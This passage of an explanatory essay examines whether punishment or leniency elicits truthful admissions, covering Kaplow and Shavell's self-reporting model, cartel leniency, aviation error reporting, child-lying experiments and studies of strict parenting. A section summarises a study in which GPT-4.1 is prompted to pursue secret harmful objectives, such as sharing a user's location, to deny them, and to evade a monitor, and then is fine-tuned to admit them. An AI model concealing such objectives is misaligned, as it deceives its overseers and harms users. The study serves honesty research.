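This is a good defence of punishment as a way to reduce misdeeds, but a much weaker defence of it as a way to get the truth. A child who values peeking at 9.5 will still peek and lie about it, and will now get away with it 70% of the time instead of 40%. The reply also assumes that concealment takes the same effort every time. Once the child has learned to keep a straight face, the 3 for that effort drops out, leaving only 6 to weigh against the value of peeking, and the child who had given up peeking will find it worthwhile again.

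Sanchirico proposes relying less on penalties for concealment and more on making concealment less likely to work. Investigators can bar witnesses from using notes during questioning, which makes an invented story harder to keep consistent, and can offer leniency to employees who secretly keep copies of documents.

Ecuador later tried something similar with false costs. Many firms were deducting purchases from "ghost firms", fake companies that exist only to issue receipts. The receipts tended to fall just below $5,000, the amount above which payments must go through the banking system. The ghost firms were hard to pursue because they vanished and reappeared under new names. So in 2016 the tax authority wrote to more than 1,500 of their clients and required them to remove the false deductions from past returns. Many again failed to respond. But Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) found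 in *Ghosting the Tax Authority* that reported income tax rose by $20.6 million within three months, and that the average firm that responded added 81% to the tax it had originally declared.

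## The case for sparing those who admit

A child who admits to peeking does not have to receive the same penalty as one who is found out. So far, the arithmetic has used one number for both, the misdeed penalty F. A third view of punishment separates them. It holds that honesty depends less on how severe the penalties are than on the gap between the penalty for admitting and the penalty for a detected lie, and that the simplest way to widen this gap is to go easy on people who admit.

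Let r be the penalty for somebody who admits, while a detected liar still receives F + L. The truth is then cheaper when

p(F + L) > r, or p > r / (F + L)

With F and L both at 10, cutting r from 10 to 2 lowers the required detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1. Keeping r at 10 and raising L to 90 would have the same effect, because the required rate depends only on the ratio of r to F + L. But a detected liar would then receive a penalty of 100 instead of 20.

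A discount also makes skill at lying less valuable. In the earlier example, a child who could halve the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.3 did better to lie whenever the effort of learning the skill counted for less than 4. With r at 2, the skilled lie still brings an average penalty of 6, so the child does better to admit even if the skill takes no effort to learn. Lying is the better choice only for a child who can get the detection rate below 0.1.

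### Kaplow and Shavell's model

The obvious objection is that a cheap admission makes the misdeed itself cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not happen. They added admissions to Becker's model of punishment:

1. Each person can commit an act that harms others, and gains b from it. The gain differs from person to person.
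2. Anybody who commits the act can report it and pay a fixed sanction r.
3. The authority examines a share p of the people who reported nothing, at a cost of c each. Anybody it finds to have committed the act pays a larger sanction s.

Suppose a wrongdoer gains b from an act and has a probability p of being caught and given a penalty s, but can report the act and take a penalty r instead. They will report if r is no more than ps, the expected penalty for keeping quiet. People commit the act when b is at least ps if there is no reporting scheme, and when b is at least the smaller of r and ps if there is one. So if the authority sets r equal to ps, the same people commit the act as before, but they all report it, exchanging a small chance of a large penalty for a small penalty that is certain.

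The authority also saves money, because it no longer has to examine people who have reported. Suppose 200 people in a population of 1,000 commit the act, and the authority examines 10% of people at $50 each. Examining 100 people costs $5,000 when nobody reports, but if all 200 report, the authority examines only 10% of the remaining 800, which costs $4,000. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they no longer face a gamble. And the authority can threaten wrongdoers who stay silent with prison without having to imprison anybody.

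In the model, everyone the authority examines is innocent, so the examinations never find anything. They still have to continue, because without them a wrongdoer would have no reason to pay even a small r. Leniency therefore depends on detection, as deterrence does.

### How large the discount can be

In the running example, s is F + L, or 20, so an admission penalty of 20p leaves deterrence unchanged. A penalty of 2 does so only if the parent catches 10% of lies. The table shows how much a child who peeks can expect to lose by admitting it or denying it, whichever loses less.

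| Detection rate | Cost of peeking when an admission costs 10 | Cost of peeking when an admission costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 (deny) | 1 (deny) |
| 0.1 | 2 (deny) | 2 (either) |
| 0.3 | 6 (deny) | 2 (admit) |
| 0.6 | 10 (admit) | 2 (admit) |

At a detection rate of 0.3, a child who values peeking at 4 would leave the toy alone under the old penalties. After the discount, the same child peeks and admits it. The objection therefore holds when the discount is too generous for the detection rate. An admission penalty just under 6 would have led children who peeked to admit it, with almost no loss of deterrence, and at a detection rate of 0.6 the parent needs no discount. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that, in police cases, the reduction for confessing should be large when there is little evidence and small when the evidence is already strong.

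Mistaken accusations also limit how far the penalty for admitting can be reduced. Adults catch 47.5% of children's lies and disbelieve about 36% of their true statements. If a child who is disbelieved receives a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for denying is 9.5 for a guilty child and 7.2 for an innocent one. With an admission penalty between those figures, the guilty child does better to confess and the innocent child does better to deny. With an admission penalty of 2, both do better to confess, so the adult would hear many more admissions and could not tell which were true.

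A single discount also cannot suit everybody. Take the firm where half of the expense cheats are clumsy and are caught 80% of the time, and the other half are skilled and are caught 10% of the time. The average rate is 45%, so the firm might set the admission penalty at 9. Clumsy cheats will come forward because they expect to lose 16 by keeping quiet, but skilled ones will not because they expect to lose only 2. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why some wrongdoers never report. Others don't know the rules or underestimate the risk. Kaplow and Shavell also think that most real discounts are too small.

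### Cartels that race to confess

Competition authorities have tested leniency on the largest scale, by offering it to members of cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1978, the United States has offered leniency to members who confess, but the programme achieved little until it was revised in 1993. Under the policy set out in the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008), the first conspirator to confess and cooperate could avoid conviction, fines and prison. The department did not change the 1993 version until April 2022, according to *Antitrust Division Updates* (Price and Burnham, 2022).

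Companies that disclose early can receive much lighter penalties than those that don't. Pillsbury's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* gives the example of an investigation into the broiler chicken market, in which Tyson disclosed early and received leniency while Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million.

A discount for confessing affects a cartel more than a lone wrongdoer, because each member has to worry about the others. Suppose two firms each face a fine of 20 and the authority, working alone, finds 10% of cartels, so the average fine for keeping quiet is 2. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other will confess, its own chance of a fine if it keeps quiet rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the average fine rises to 11. Leniency has raised the detection rate without extra work by the authority. The firms still face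 a penalty for colluding, since only the first to confess escapes the fine. If both race to confess and each is equally likely to win, each faces an average fine of 10. A child alone with a toy has no accomplice, so evidence from cartels probably overstates the effect a discount would have at home.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined 20 years of US cartel cases. Borrell, García and colleagues (2022), in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*, report that the data covered 207 cartels discovered between 1985 and 2005, and that discoveries peaked after leniency was introduced and then fell back. Miller found the evidence consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. Discoveries should rise at first if leniency exposes more existing cartels, and later fall if it discourages new ones. But discoveries would also fall if the remaining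 cartels had learned to hide better. Miller could count only the cartels that the authorities had found, just as a parent can count only the lies they catch.

Economists have tried to get round this problem by looking at how long discovered cartels had lasted. In a model by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, a better detection policy makes the most fragile cartels break up at once. The cartels left for the authorities to discover are sturdier, so the average age of discovered cartels rises at first, then falls as the policy makes collusion harder to sustain. Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, found this pattern after the European Commission made its leniency policy more generous in 2002. But only five of the 126 European cartels in the study had formed after the change, so the evidence for the later fall came mainly from the United States.

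Borrell, García and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*. The European Union introduced leniency in 1996, but Spain did not offer it for purely national cartels until 2008, so they could check cases in one jurisdiction against cases in the other. Across 243 cases, the duration of discovered cartels rose by about 98% in the short run and fell by about 57% in the long run. They conclude that leniency discourages new cartels, but they could not determine whether it also makes the most committed cartels more stable. If such cartels now escape discovery, that would also make the discovered ones look shorter-lived.

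If leniency lowered the expected penalty for collusion, more cartels should form. Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, but they found some association with fewer cartels forming. That is weak evidence of deterrence, but it is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

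Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered cartels, because the researchers can see all of them. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that enforcement without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices they charged. Participants were using the fines to punish one another, even at a cost to themselves. In the published version, leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Paying people to report, in effect a negative penalty for admission, brought prices down to the competitive level. Lighter penalties for admission therefore did not increase wrongdoing overall, but they did leave a more persistent group of wrongdoers, as the selection argument would predict.

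A 2004 US law increased the incentive to confess to a cartel by raising the maximum criminal penalties and limiting the damages that a confessing firm owes its victims. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found little change afterwards in the number of applications for leniency, but more of the successful applicants revealed crimes that the government had not known about. Those admissions are the most valuable, since a firm that confesses during an investigation may be reporting only what the authority was about to find.

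Firms can also exploit the discount. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show in a theoretical model that firms colluding on several products may set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a less valuable product, so that they can confess to it and reduce the chance of conviction in the others. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that authorities may use leniency to collect many convictions at the expense of deterrence. An authority that waits for confessions and neglects its own investigations also lowers p, which leaves the discount too small to make anybody confess. FREE Policy Briefs reports that 89 of the 510 cartel members fined by the European Commission between 1998 and 2014 were multiple offenders. Leniency does not reform everybody, but without a comparable figure from before the programme, we cannot tell whether it made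 repeat offences more common.

### Pilots who report their own errors

Another answer to the objection is to restrict leniency to unintentional misdeeds. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has done this since 1976 for pilots and others in aviation. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA, which removes names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licences, therefore does not learn from the report who made the error.

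If the FAA discovers the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who can prove they sent a report within ten days. The pilot loses almost nothing by admitting the violation and is protected if the FAA discovers it, so reporting is worthwhile at almost any detection rate.

The exclusions keep this immunity from becoming a licence to break the rules. It does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Pilots also lose the protection if the FAA has found them in violation of the rules within the previous five years. Since a pilot cannot plan an inadvertent error, immunity can hardly encourage one. It might make pilots slightly less careful, but they have stronger reasons to be careful than the threat of a suspension.

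The same exclusions create a different reason to lie. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately gains by reporting it as a mistake, and investigators can check a plane's altitude much more easily than a pilot's intention. The scheme is more useful to an authority that mainly wants to learn what went wrong, as hospitals do when they collect error reports, than to one that needs to know whether someone acted deliberately.

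### Training a model to admit

Engineers can encourage a language model to admit its lies without punishing them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They used each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, which made 770 examples. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate both the answers and the replies, so the model was taught to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions it answered falsely 39% of the time, but described its answers accurately in 96% of cases.

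They then tested the model on something much further from a school quiz. In four long tasks, it had an ordinary job and a hidden objective:

- While booking travel for visitors, it was to use only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper.
- While planning a day trip, it was to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely.
- In two tutoring tasks, it was to get the user's email address or to send the user a suspicious link.

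The researchers put the hidden objective in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, along with an order to keep it secret. Control runs had no hidden objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had been pursuing a secret objective. They produced 20 transcripts of each kind for every task and asked the question ten times for each transcript.

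They scored the replies with a measure called F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admitted to one. Precision is the share of admissions that were true. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model admits to a hidden objective in 190 of the 200 trials where it has one and in 10 of the 200 where it doesn't. Its precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.95. A model that never admits to one has an F1 of 0, while a model that always does has an F1 of 0.67, because its recall is perfect but its precision is only 0.5. A high score therefore requires the model to admit to a hidden objective when it has one and not otherwise.

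Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time and scored 0. Afterward, it averaged 0.98, with false admissions in no more than 1% of control trials. It scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on questions about honesty or compliance with the rules, but only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about harm. One reason may be that an overpriced flight is undesirable without being obviously harmful.

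The model also revealed its objective. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. When they gave the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, the results held up in three of the four tasks.

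The training did not make the model behave better. The model completed the hidden objectives about as often as before, with success rates between 45% and 100%, and could still evade a separate monitor. This is the outcome in which children keep peeking but start to admit it. The admissions are useful to somebody who will ask the question and act on the answer, but they do not protect the user whose location the model has already shared. The result also does not settle whether lighter penalties for those who admit encourage misdeeds, because the model's hidden objectives came from a prompt and it had no penalty to weigh.

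The prompt also makes it harder to tell honesty from disobedience, because a model that admits to the objective disobeys an order to keep it secret. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The false answers in the training data caused this decline. They also seem to have been essential to the result, because when the researchers trained only the admissions and not the false answers, the model revealed no details of its objectives in any task.

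Another comparison suggests that disobedience doesn't fully explain the effect. Li and colleagues built training sets from very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. The two sets had the same first answers, but the admissions matched the facts in one and the model's beliefs in the other. Training on the facts largely removed the effect on hidden objectives, while training on the beliefs restored much of it. So something closer to honesty, in the sense of saying what one believes, seems to have carried over from the quiz to the secret tasks.

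Li and colleagues caution that their results might not carry over to objectives that a model learned in training rather than read in a prompt. A model might also be unable to put such an objective into words, and then a greater willingness to admit it would help little.

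## Children threatened with punishment

Most young children who peek at a forbidden toy deny it even when nobody has threatened them, so any effect of punishment has to be measured against an already high rate of lying. On the deterrence view, harsher penalties should lead fewer children to peek, or more of those who peek to admit it. If punishment teaches concealment, children who face harsher penalties should lie more often and more convincingly than others their age. Psychologists have looked for these effects by comparing children from schools and families with different discipline, and by varying what an experimenter says to a child who may have peeked.

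### Two schools in West Africa

In *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011), Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee gave the peeking task to 84 three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. Teachers at one school routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them in front of others, for offences as small as forgetting a pencil, according to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). Teachers at the other school used time-outs and scolding, and sent children to the principal for more serious offences.

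Most children at both schools peeked, even though the punitive school beat children for small offences. Its pupils may not have expected the experimenter to punish them as a teacher would. When the experimenter asked whether they had peeked, 94% of the peekers at the punitive school lied, compared with 54% at the other, according to Carol Church's summary for the University of Florida. In the 2002 experiment by Talwar and colleagues, which involved no punishment, 25 of the 43 peekers aged three and four (58%) lied, so the punitive school seems to be the unusual one.

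Its liars were also more skilled. When the experimenter asked what the toy was, they were better at deliberately naming a wrong toy or pretending not to know, instead of blurting out the right name. Talwar and Lee judged them to be as advanced as six- or seven-year-old liars in earlier studies.

Teachers who counted only the lies they caught might not notice the difference between the schools. Suppose that a follow-up question exposed 80% of liars at the non-punitive school and 50% at the punitive one. These are the rates that The Conversation gives for children aged three to four and six to seven, respectively. Out of every 100 peekers at the non-punitive school, 54 would lie and 43 of those would give themselves away. At the punitive school, 94 would lie and 47 would give themselves away. The teachers would catch almost the same number of lies at each school, but 11 lies would succeed at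 the non-punitive school and 47 at the punitive one.

Comparing only the children who lied probably understates the difference in skill between the schools. Nearly half of the peekers at the non-punitive school admitted peeking, and children who felt unable to keep up a lie had the most reason to confess. At the punitive school, almost every peeker lied, whether or not they were good at it, and as a group they still lied better.

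Talwar and Lee found this surprising, because children from punitive environments tend to lag in cognitive development. Lee suggests that harsh punishment gives children a stronger motive to find any strategy that helps them get by. According to Philip Trum in the *McGill Reporter*, Talwar's explanation is that a child who expects to be hit might as well risk a lie.

That reasoning is about the punishment for the misdeed. The punitive school beat children for many offences, so the two schools differed in the misdeed penalty F for almost everything a child could do wrong. The extra punishment for lying is unknown. Suppose that a beating counts as 30 and a detected lie adds 5. Admitting the misdeed is then the better choice only if the detection rate exceeds 30/35, or 86%. If the misdeed brings a scolding worth 5 and a lie adds another 5, the rate only has to exceed 50%. A high F alone could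 therefore produce the result. Lee offered the study as a warning to parents who use the harshest punishments when they catch a child lying, but the study did not compare schools that punished lies with schools that did not.

The children were not randomly assigned to the schools, either. Parents who choose a school that beats its pupils may also be harsher at home. *Spare the rod and develop the child* (2011), a related study from McGill University, makes this explanation less likely. It covered 63 children in kindergarten or first grade at two West African private schools with the same contrast in discipline. Their parents, mostly civil servants, professionals and merchants, approved of physical punishment equally at both schools.

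The researchers in that study tested executive function, the mental processes involved in planning, abstract thinking and waiting for a reward. Kindergarten children performed about equally well at both schools, but first-graders at the non-punitive school scored significantly higher than those at the punitive one. The similar kindergarten scores suggest that the schools had not simply admitted different kinds of children, and make it less likely that the punitive school's young liars lied well because they were better planners. But the first-graders were different children from those in kindergarten, so the gap in first grade might reflect one unusual year group rather than the school's effect.

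Testing more pupils at the two schools would not separate the effect of discipline from the effects of the schools' other differences. The measure of lying skill is open to question too. Trum reports that teachers at the punitive school also slapped pupils for wrong answers. Those pupils may hesitate to guess when answering an adult's question, and an "I don't know" about the toy would then look like skilled concealment.

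### A threat just before the question

Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison avoided these problems in an experiment on 372 children aged four to eight, which they report in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2014). The children peeked and lied at typical rates. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014), 251 peeked, and 167 of those lied about it.

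When the experimenter came back, each child heard one of six messages. Each message contained either a threat, which The Conversation quotes as "you will be in trouble if you peeked", or a reassurance that peeking did not matter. The experimenter combined the threat or reassurance with an external appeal for honesty, an internal appeal, or no appeal. In the external appeal, the experimenter promised to be pleased if the child told the truth, and in the internal appeal, the experimenter said that telling the truth was the right thing to do.

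These figures are the shares of peekers who lied. Most come from Jones (2015), *How to get kids to tell the truth?*, but the one for a threat without an appeal comes from The Conversation.

| | No appeal | External appeal | Internal appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeking does not matter | over 85% | 35% | 45% |
| Trouble for peeking | over 80% | 60% | 86% |

Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes* and The Conversation both say the threatened trouble was for looking at the toy, although McGill's headline refers to punishing children for lying and Jones describes the threat as trouble for lying. The experiment therefore raised the penalty children expected for peeking and did not mention one for lying. Without a penalty for lying, a calculating child should deny peeking unless discovery is certain.

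The results in the left-hand column fit poorly with two of the three views of punishment. A threat alone did not noticeably increase lying, but there was little room for an increase, since more than four in five peekers lied without one. Talwar's explanation, in Time, is that children who have broken a rule already know they may get into trouble, so an explicit threat adds little.

It is harder to explain why over 85% of the reassured children lied. The leniency view predicts that a child who faces no penalty for admitting will admit if there is any chance of being caught. Perhaps the children did not believe the experimenter, or they may have wanted to avoid the adult's disappointment, which a promise of no punishment does not rule out. The external appeal addressed that worry by making the admission something the adult would welcome, and lying fell to 35%. The cartel experiment by Bigoni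 and colleagues made a similar change when it turned the penalty for reporting into a payment.

The threat did the clearest harm with the internal appeal (right-hand column), where 45% of reassured children lied and 86% of threatened ones did, a difference Talwar and colleagues report as statistically significant. The effect on the external appeal is less certain. Jones gives rates of 35% and 60%, but The Conversation gives about 50% with or without a threat, which is close to the average of Jones's two figures. Each of the six groups had only about 42 peekers, so a handful of children could shift a rate by ten points. Either way, the external appeal still worked under threat, and according to Brenneman (2014), in *You Want Students to Tell the Truth?*, it was the only appeal that did.

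A small extension of the earlier arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose that an appeal makes telling the truth worth an extra amount a to the child. With no lie penalty, admitting costs F − a and lying costs pF on average, so the truth is the better choice when

a > (1 − p)F

If peeking does not matter, F is zero and any appeal is enough. If F is 10 and the child thinks a lie has a 0.4 chance of being detected, the appeal has to be worth more than 6, so an external appeal worth 7 would work but an internal appeal worth 4 would not. Brenneman quotes the researchers' view that young children care most about pleasing adults, which is a reason to expect the external appeal to be worth more.

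On this account, the threat outweighs the child's conscience without changing it. The threat could also have weakened the child's conscience, by making the child think about staying out of trouble rather than about right and wrong. That would be more serious, because the child might remain less honest after the threat was gone. The experiment cannot show which happened, because the experimenter questioned each child only once.

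The experiment provides little evidence about whether threats produce better liars, because a child who hears a threat seconds before answering has a motive to lie well but no time to practise. Older children kept up their lies better than younger ones, and the published summary reports no effect of the threat on this skill. The threat also came after the child had peeked or resisted, so it could not have deterred peeking.

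Talwar concluded in the McGill release that "punishment does not promote truth-telling". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that threatening to punish the misdeed does not promote truth-telling and can cancel the effect of appealing to the child's sense of what is right. Most of the children, according to Brenneman, came from white middle- and upper-income families, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

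### Stories in which liars suffer

A group that included Lee and Talwar came closer to varying the lie penalty by telling children about liars who suffer for it. McGill University's *Stories that motivate children to be honest* (2014) describes the experiment, in which 268 children aged three to seven had the chance to peek. The experimenter came back and read each child one of four stories before asking for the truth:

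- In "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", lying leads to public humiliation or even death.
- In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", the young Washington admits to cutting down his father's favourite tree, and his father praises him for it.
- "The Tortoise and the Hare" has nothing to do with honesty and served as the comparison.

The two stories about punished liars produced no more admissions than "The Tortoise and the Hare." Children who heard the Washington story were three times as likely to tell the truth as children who heard the other stories. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave the Washington story an unhappy ending, so the children were responding to the praise and not just to the example of a boy who owned up.

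This experiment is weak evidence against punishing lies, because the children did not face a punishment themselves. Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies, but the children knew that theirs would not, and they thought the experimenter had seen nothing. The experiment does suggest that frightening examples add little to what children already expect. Even the benefit of moral stories is in some doubt, since Sai and colleagues call the evidence for it limited and controversial.

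Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024) describes a later experiment that tested the parts of such a story separately. In the story, a character breaks a window with a bouncy ball. Some children heard the character admit it, others heard only the mother say that the truth would please her, and a third group heard both, followed by the mother's praise. Children of all ages were most likely to confess to peeking after the full version. Angela Evans, a psychologist at Brock, advises parents to reduce the punishment for a misdeed when the child admits it, and to tell the child that they will. Her advice applies the leniency view at home, but the experiment tested stories and praise, and did not offer any child a lighter penalty.

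Children of different ages also expect different reactions to a confession. Scientific American's *Older Kids Are More Likely to Confess to Bad Deeds* reports a study in which Craig Smith and colleagues told 48 children, aged four to nine, about a child who takes a classmate's toy or sweets and then lies or confesses. More of the four- and five-year-olds thought the child would feel better after lying and escaping punishment, and they imagined a parent would be angry at a confession. The older children more often expected the parent to be pleased.

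Children of any age who linked confessing with good feelings were more likely to confess, according to their parents. This fits the experiments with appeals, but parents can report only the misdeeds they know about, so a child who hides misdeeds well might seem to confess nearly all of them.

### Strict parents

Experimenters cannot ethically punish children harshly, so the evidence on harsh punishment at home comes from following families over time. NUS (2026), a release from the National University of Singapore, describes two such studies. The first followed 302 families while the children were aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment at seven, such as slapping or spanking, predicted more deceptive behaviour at eight. Deceptive behaviour also seemed to lead to harsher punishment, since children who were more deceptive at eight were punished more harshly at nine.

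The second finding makes every comparison at a single age harder to interpret. If lying leads parents to punish, harshly punished children will lie more even if punishment has no effect on them. Measuring punishment a year before the lying makes this explanation less likely, but it does not show that punishment causes lying. For example, an impulsive child might provoke a spanking at seven and cheat at a game at eight without the spanking having contributed to the cheating.

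The researchers say that strict parenting causes dishonesty indirectly, through the way children see themselves. Harshly punished children more often held beliefs such as "I have to do well to be liked", and these beliefs helped to explain the link with deception. This is still a causal claim, and it needs the same kind of evidence as a direct one. The process also differs from weighing penalties, because a child who cannot bear to have made a mistake has a reason to hide it even from an adult who would not punish it.

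The study distinguished harsh punishment from two other forms of what the researchers call negative control, which a second NUS release identifies as discipline and ignoring. Neither predicted later deception the way harsh punishment did, so the result does not support letting everything pass.

The second Singapore study measured cheating, not lying. *Authoritarian parenting at 4.5 years predicts children's cheating at 6 years* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) used data from 479 families. When the children were four and a half, mothers described how authoritarian both parents were, meaning how far they combined tight control with little warmth or explanation. The children also did a drawing task on an Etch-a-Sketch, which the researchers used to measure self-criticism. A year and a half later, the children played a dart game in which they could cheat, and 61% did.

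Children with more authoritarian fathers were more likely to cheat at darts, and their greater self-criticism partly explained the link. Cheating counts here as a misdeed, and the result does not show whether these children would have lied about it. But under the deterrence view, a strict upbringing should at least reduce misdeeds, so the result is still a problem for that view. Yu favours the explanation that self-critical children cheat to avoid feeling inadequate. If so, a father's strictness would make winning more important to the child as well as making it worse to be caught. However, the study relied on mothers' opinions of fathers, and a difficult child may provoke strictness at four as easily as at eight.

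Results from other countries are mixed. Carl and Bussey (2025), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal influence of parenting practices on children's antisocial lie-telling*, measured actual lies about a misdeed among children aged three to 15. Children whose parents favoured harsh punishment lied more at the time, but not a year later. Warm and supportive parenting was not linked to less lying at the time, but it predicted less lying a year later. Both links appeared in only one of the two situations the researchers used.

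The Singapore researchers did find a link between harsh punishment and deception a year later, so the studies' results differ even over the same interval. Differences in the children's ages or in how the researchers measured parenting and lying might explain this. The immediate link that Carl and Bussey found could mean that fear of punishment makes children lie at the time without shaping their later character, or that parents come to favour harsh punishment because their child lies.

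In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022) gave 196 Romanian children aged 9 to 11 a trivia game in which they could peek at the answers. Children of rejecting parents were more likely to lie. Children who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently were more likely to cheat and lie, and were better at keeping up a lie. Rejection is different from punishment, since a parent's warmth does not determine how often they punish.

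Prodan and colleagues describe earlier findings on parenting and dishonesty as inconsistent. One study they review linked harsh parental discipline to academic cheating among students, but another found no association between preschoolers' cheating and their parents' behavior. The psychologists Magda Stouthamer-Loeber and Rolf Loeber found more deception among children who received little supervision and discipline, as the deterrence view would predict. These results are compatible if consistent rules and attention reduce dishonesty while beatings and rejection do not, but none of these studies compares the two kinds of parenting directly enough to establish that.

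### Whether restraint outlasts the threat

A penalty might do more good if it also changed what the child wanted. Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith thought that a mild threat could do this better than a severe one. They reasoned from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict and try to reconcile them. A child who wants a toy but isn't playing with it has two such beliefs. A severe threat gives the child a good reason not to play, so the conflict is small. If the threat is mild, the reason is weaker, and the child may resolve the conflict by deciding that the toy is less appealing than it seemed.

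Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool:

1. The experimenter showed the child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a fire engine, and had the child choose between every pair. The choices gave a ranking from one to five.
2. The experimenter put the second-ranked toy on a table and told the child not to play with it. In the mild version, the experimenter would be annoyed if the child did. In the severe version, the experimenter would be very angry, would take all the toys home for good and would think the child was just a baby.
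3. The child stayed alone with the toys for ten minutes while the experimenter watched through a one-way mirror.
4. The experimenter came back, let the child play briefly with everything and repeated the choices.

Each child went through both versions about 45 days apart, half of them starting with the mild threat. Several weeks later, 11 of the children did a third version, in which the experimenter simply took the second-ranked toy out of the room. These are the numbers of children whose ranking of that toy changed:

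| | Ranked it lower | No change | Ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| No threat, toy removed | 0 | 4 | 7 |

No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, although one or two touched it, so the severe threat prevented play no better than the mild one. After the mild threat, the toy also lost some of its appeal. The severe threat did not itself make the toy more attractive, since the toy rose just as much in the rankings when the experimenter took it away without a threat (third row). The mild threat counteracted that rise.

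The effect may have lasted. When the children returned after 45 days, five of the 11 who had first received the mild threat still ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had first received the severe one. With so few children, that difference was not statistically significant. The rankings also measured only how much the children liked the toy, and they might still play with a toy they had ranked lower when nobody was watching.

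Jonathan Freedman tested behaviour directly in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He gave children a severe or mild threat not to play with a very desirable toy. Those who left it alone had another chance to play with it several weeks later, with the threat removed. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, cites the experiment as evidence that the effect of a mild threat lasts for several weeks. If so, a mild threat has an advantage over the speeding fines in Finland, whose effect soon wore off, and over tax audits, which may work only while people expect another one.

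This gives parents a reason to use the smallest penalty that stops a misdeed. It is less clear that the same approach would work for lies. Dissonance can change a child's attitude only if the mild threat first changes the child's behaviour, as it did for every child in the toy experiment. In Talwar's experiment with 372 children, more than 80% of the children who peeked and heard only a threat lied, so few of them had truthful behaviour to explain to themselves. An appeal that leads most children to tell the truth seems a better starting point, because they could not attribute their honesty to a threat. Talwar and colleagues did not retest the children later to see whether the effect had lasted.

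### The penalty for the misdeed and the penalty for the lie

None of these studies varied the penalty for the misdeed separately from the penalty for lying, although a harsher penalty for the misdeed should discourage admissions and a harsher penalty for lying should encourage them. The West African schools differed in how they punished almost everything. Talwar threatened to punish only the peeking, and in the stories the penalty for lying fell on fictional characters. The Singapore researchers measured how harshly parents punished, but not what they punished for. No experimenter caught a child in a lie, punished the lie and then tested the same child again.

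An experiment could use small penalties, such as losing some of 20 stickers. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter would tell each child the penalty for having peeked, F, and the additional penalty for a detected lie, L.

| F | L | Total for a detected lie | Detection rate above which truth is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |

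On the deterrence view, children should lie least in the second row and most in the third, even though a detected liar loses ten stickers in both. They should lie about equally often in the first and last rows. But liars in the last row stand to lose four times as much as those in the first, so if punishment teaches concealment, they should become better at answering follow-up questions. The experiment would need several rounds, with a new toy each time, so that the children could learn from what happened after their last lie. Children who admitted to peeking would still lose F stickers. The hidden camera would let the experimenter punish a fixed share of the lies without mistaking a true answer for a lie.

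## Animals punished for forbidden acts

For about a century, psychologists have punished animals harshly to see what they do afterwards, which researchers cannot do with children. One of their questions was whether animals stop a punished act altogether or only while the punisher is present.

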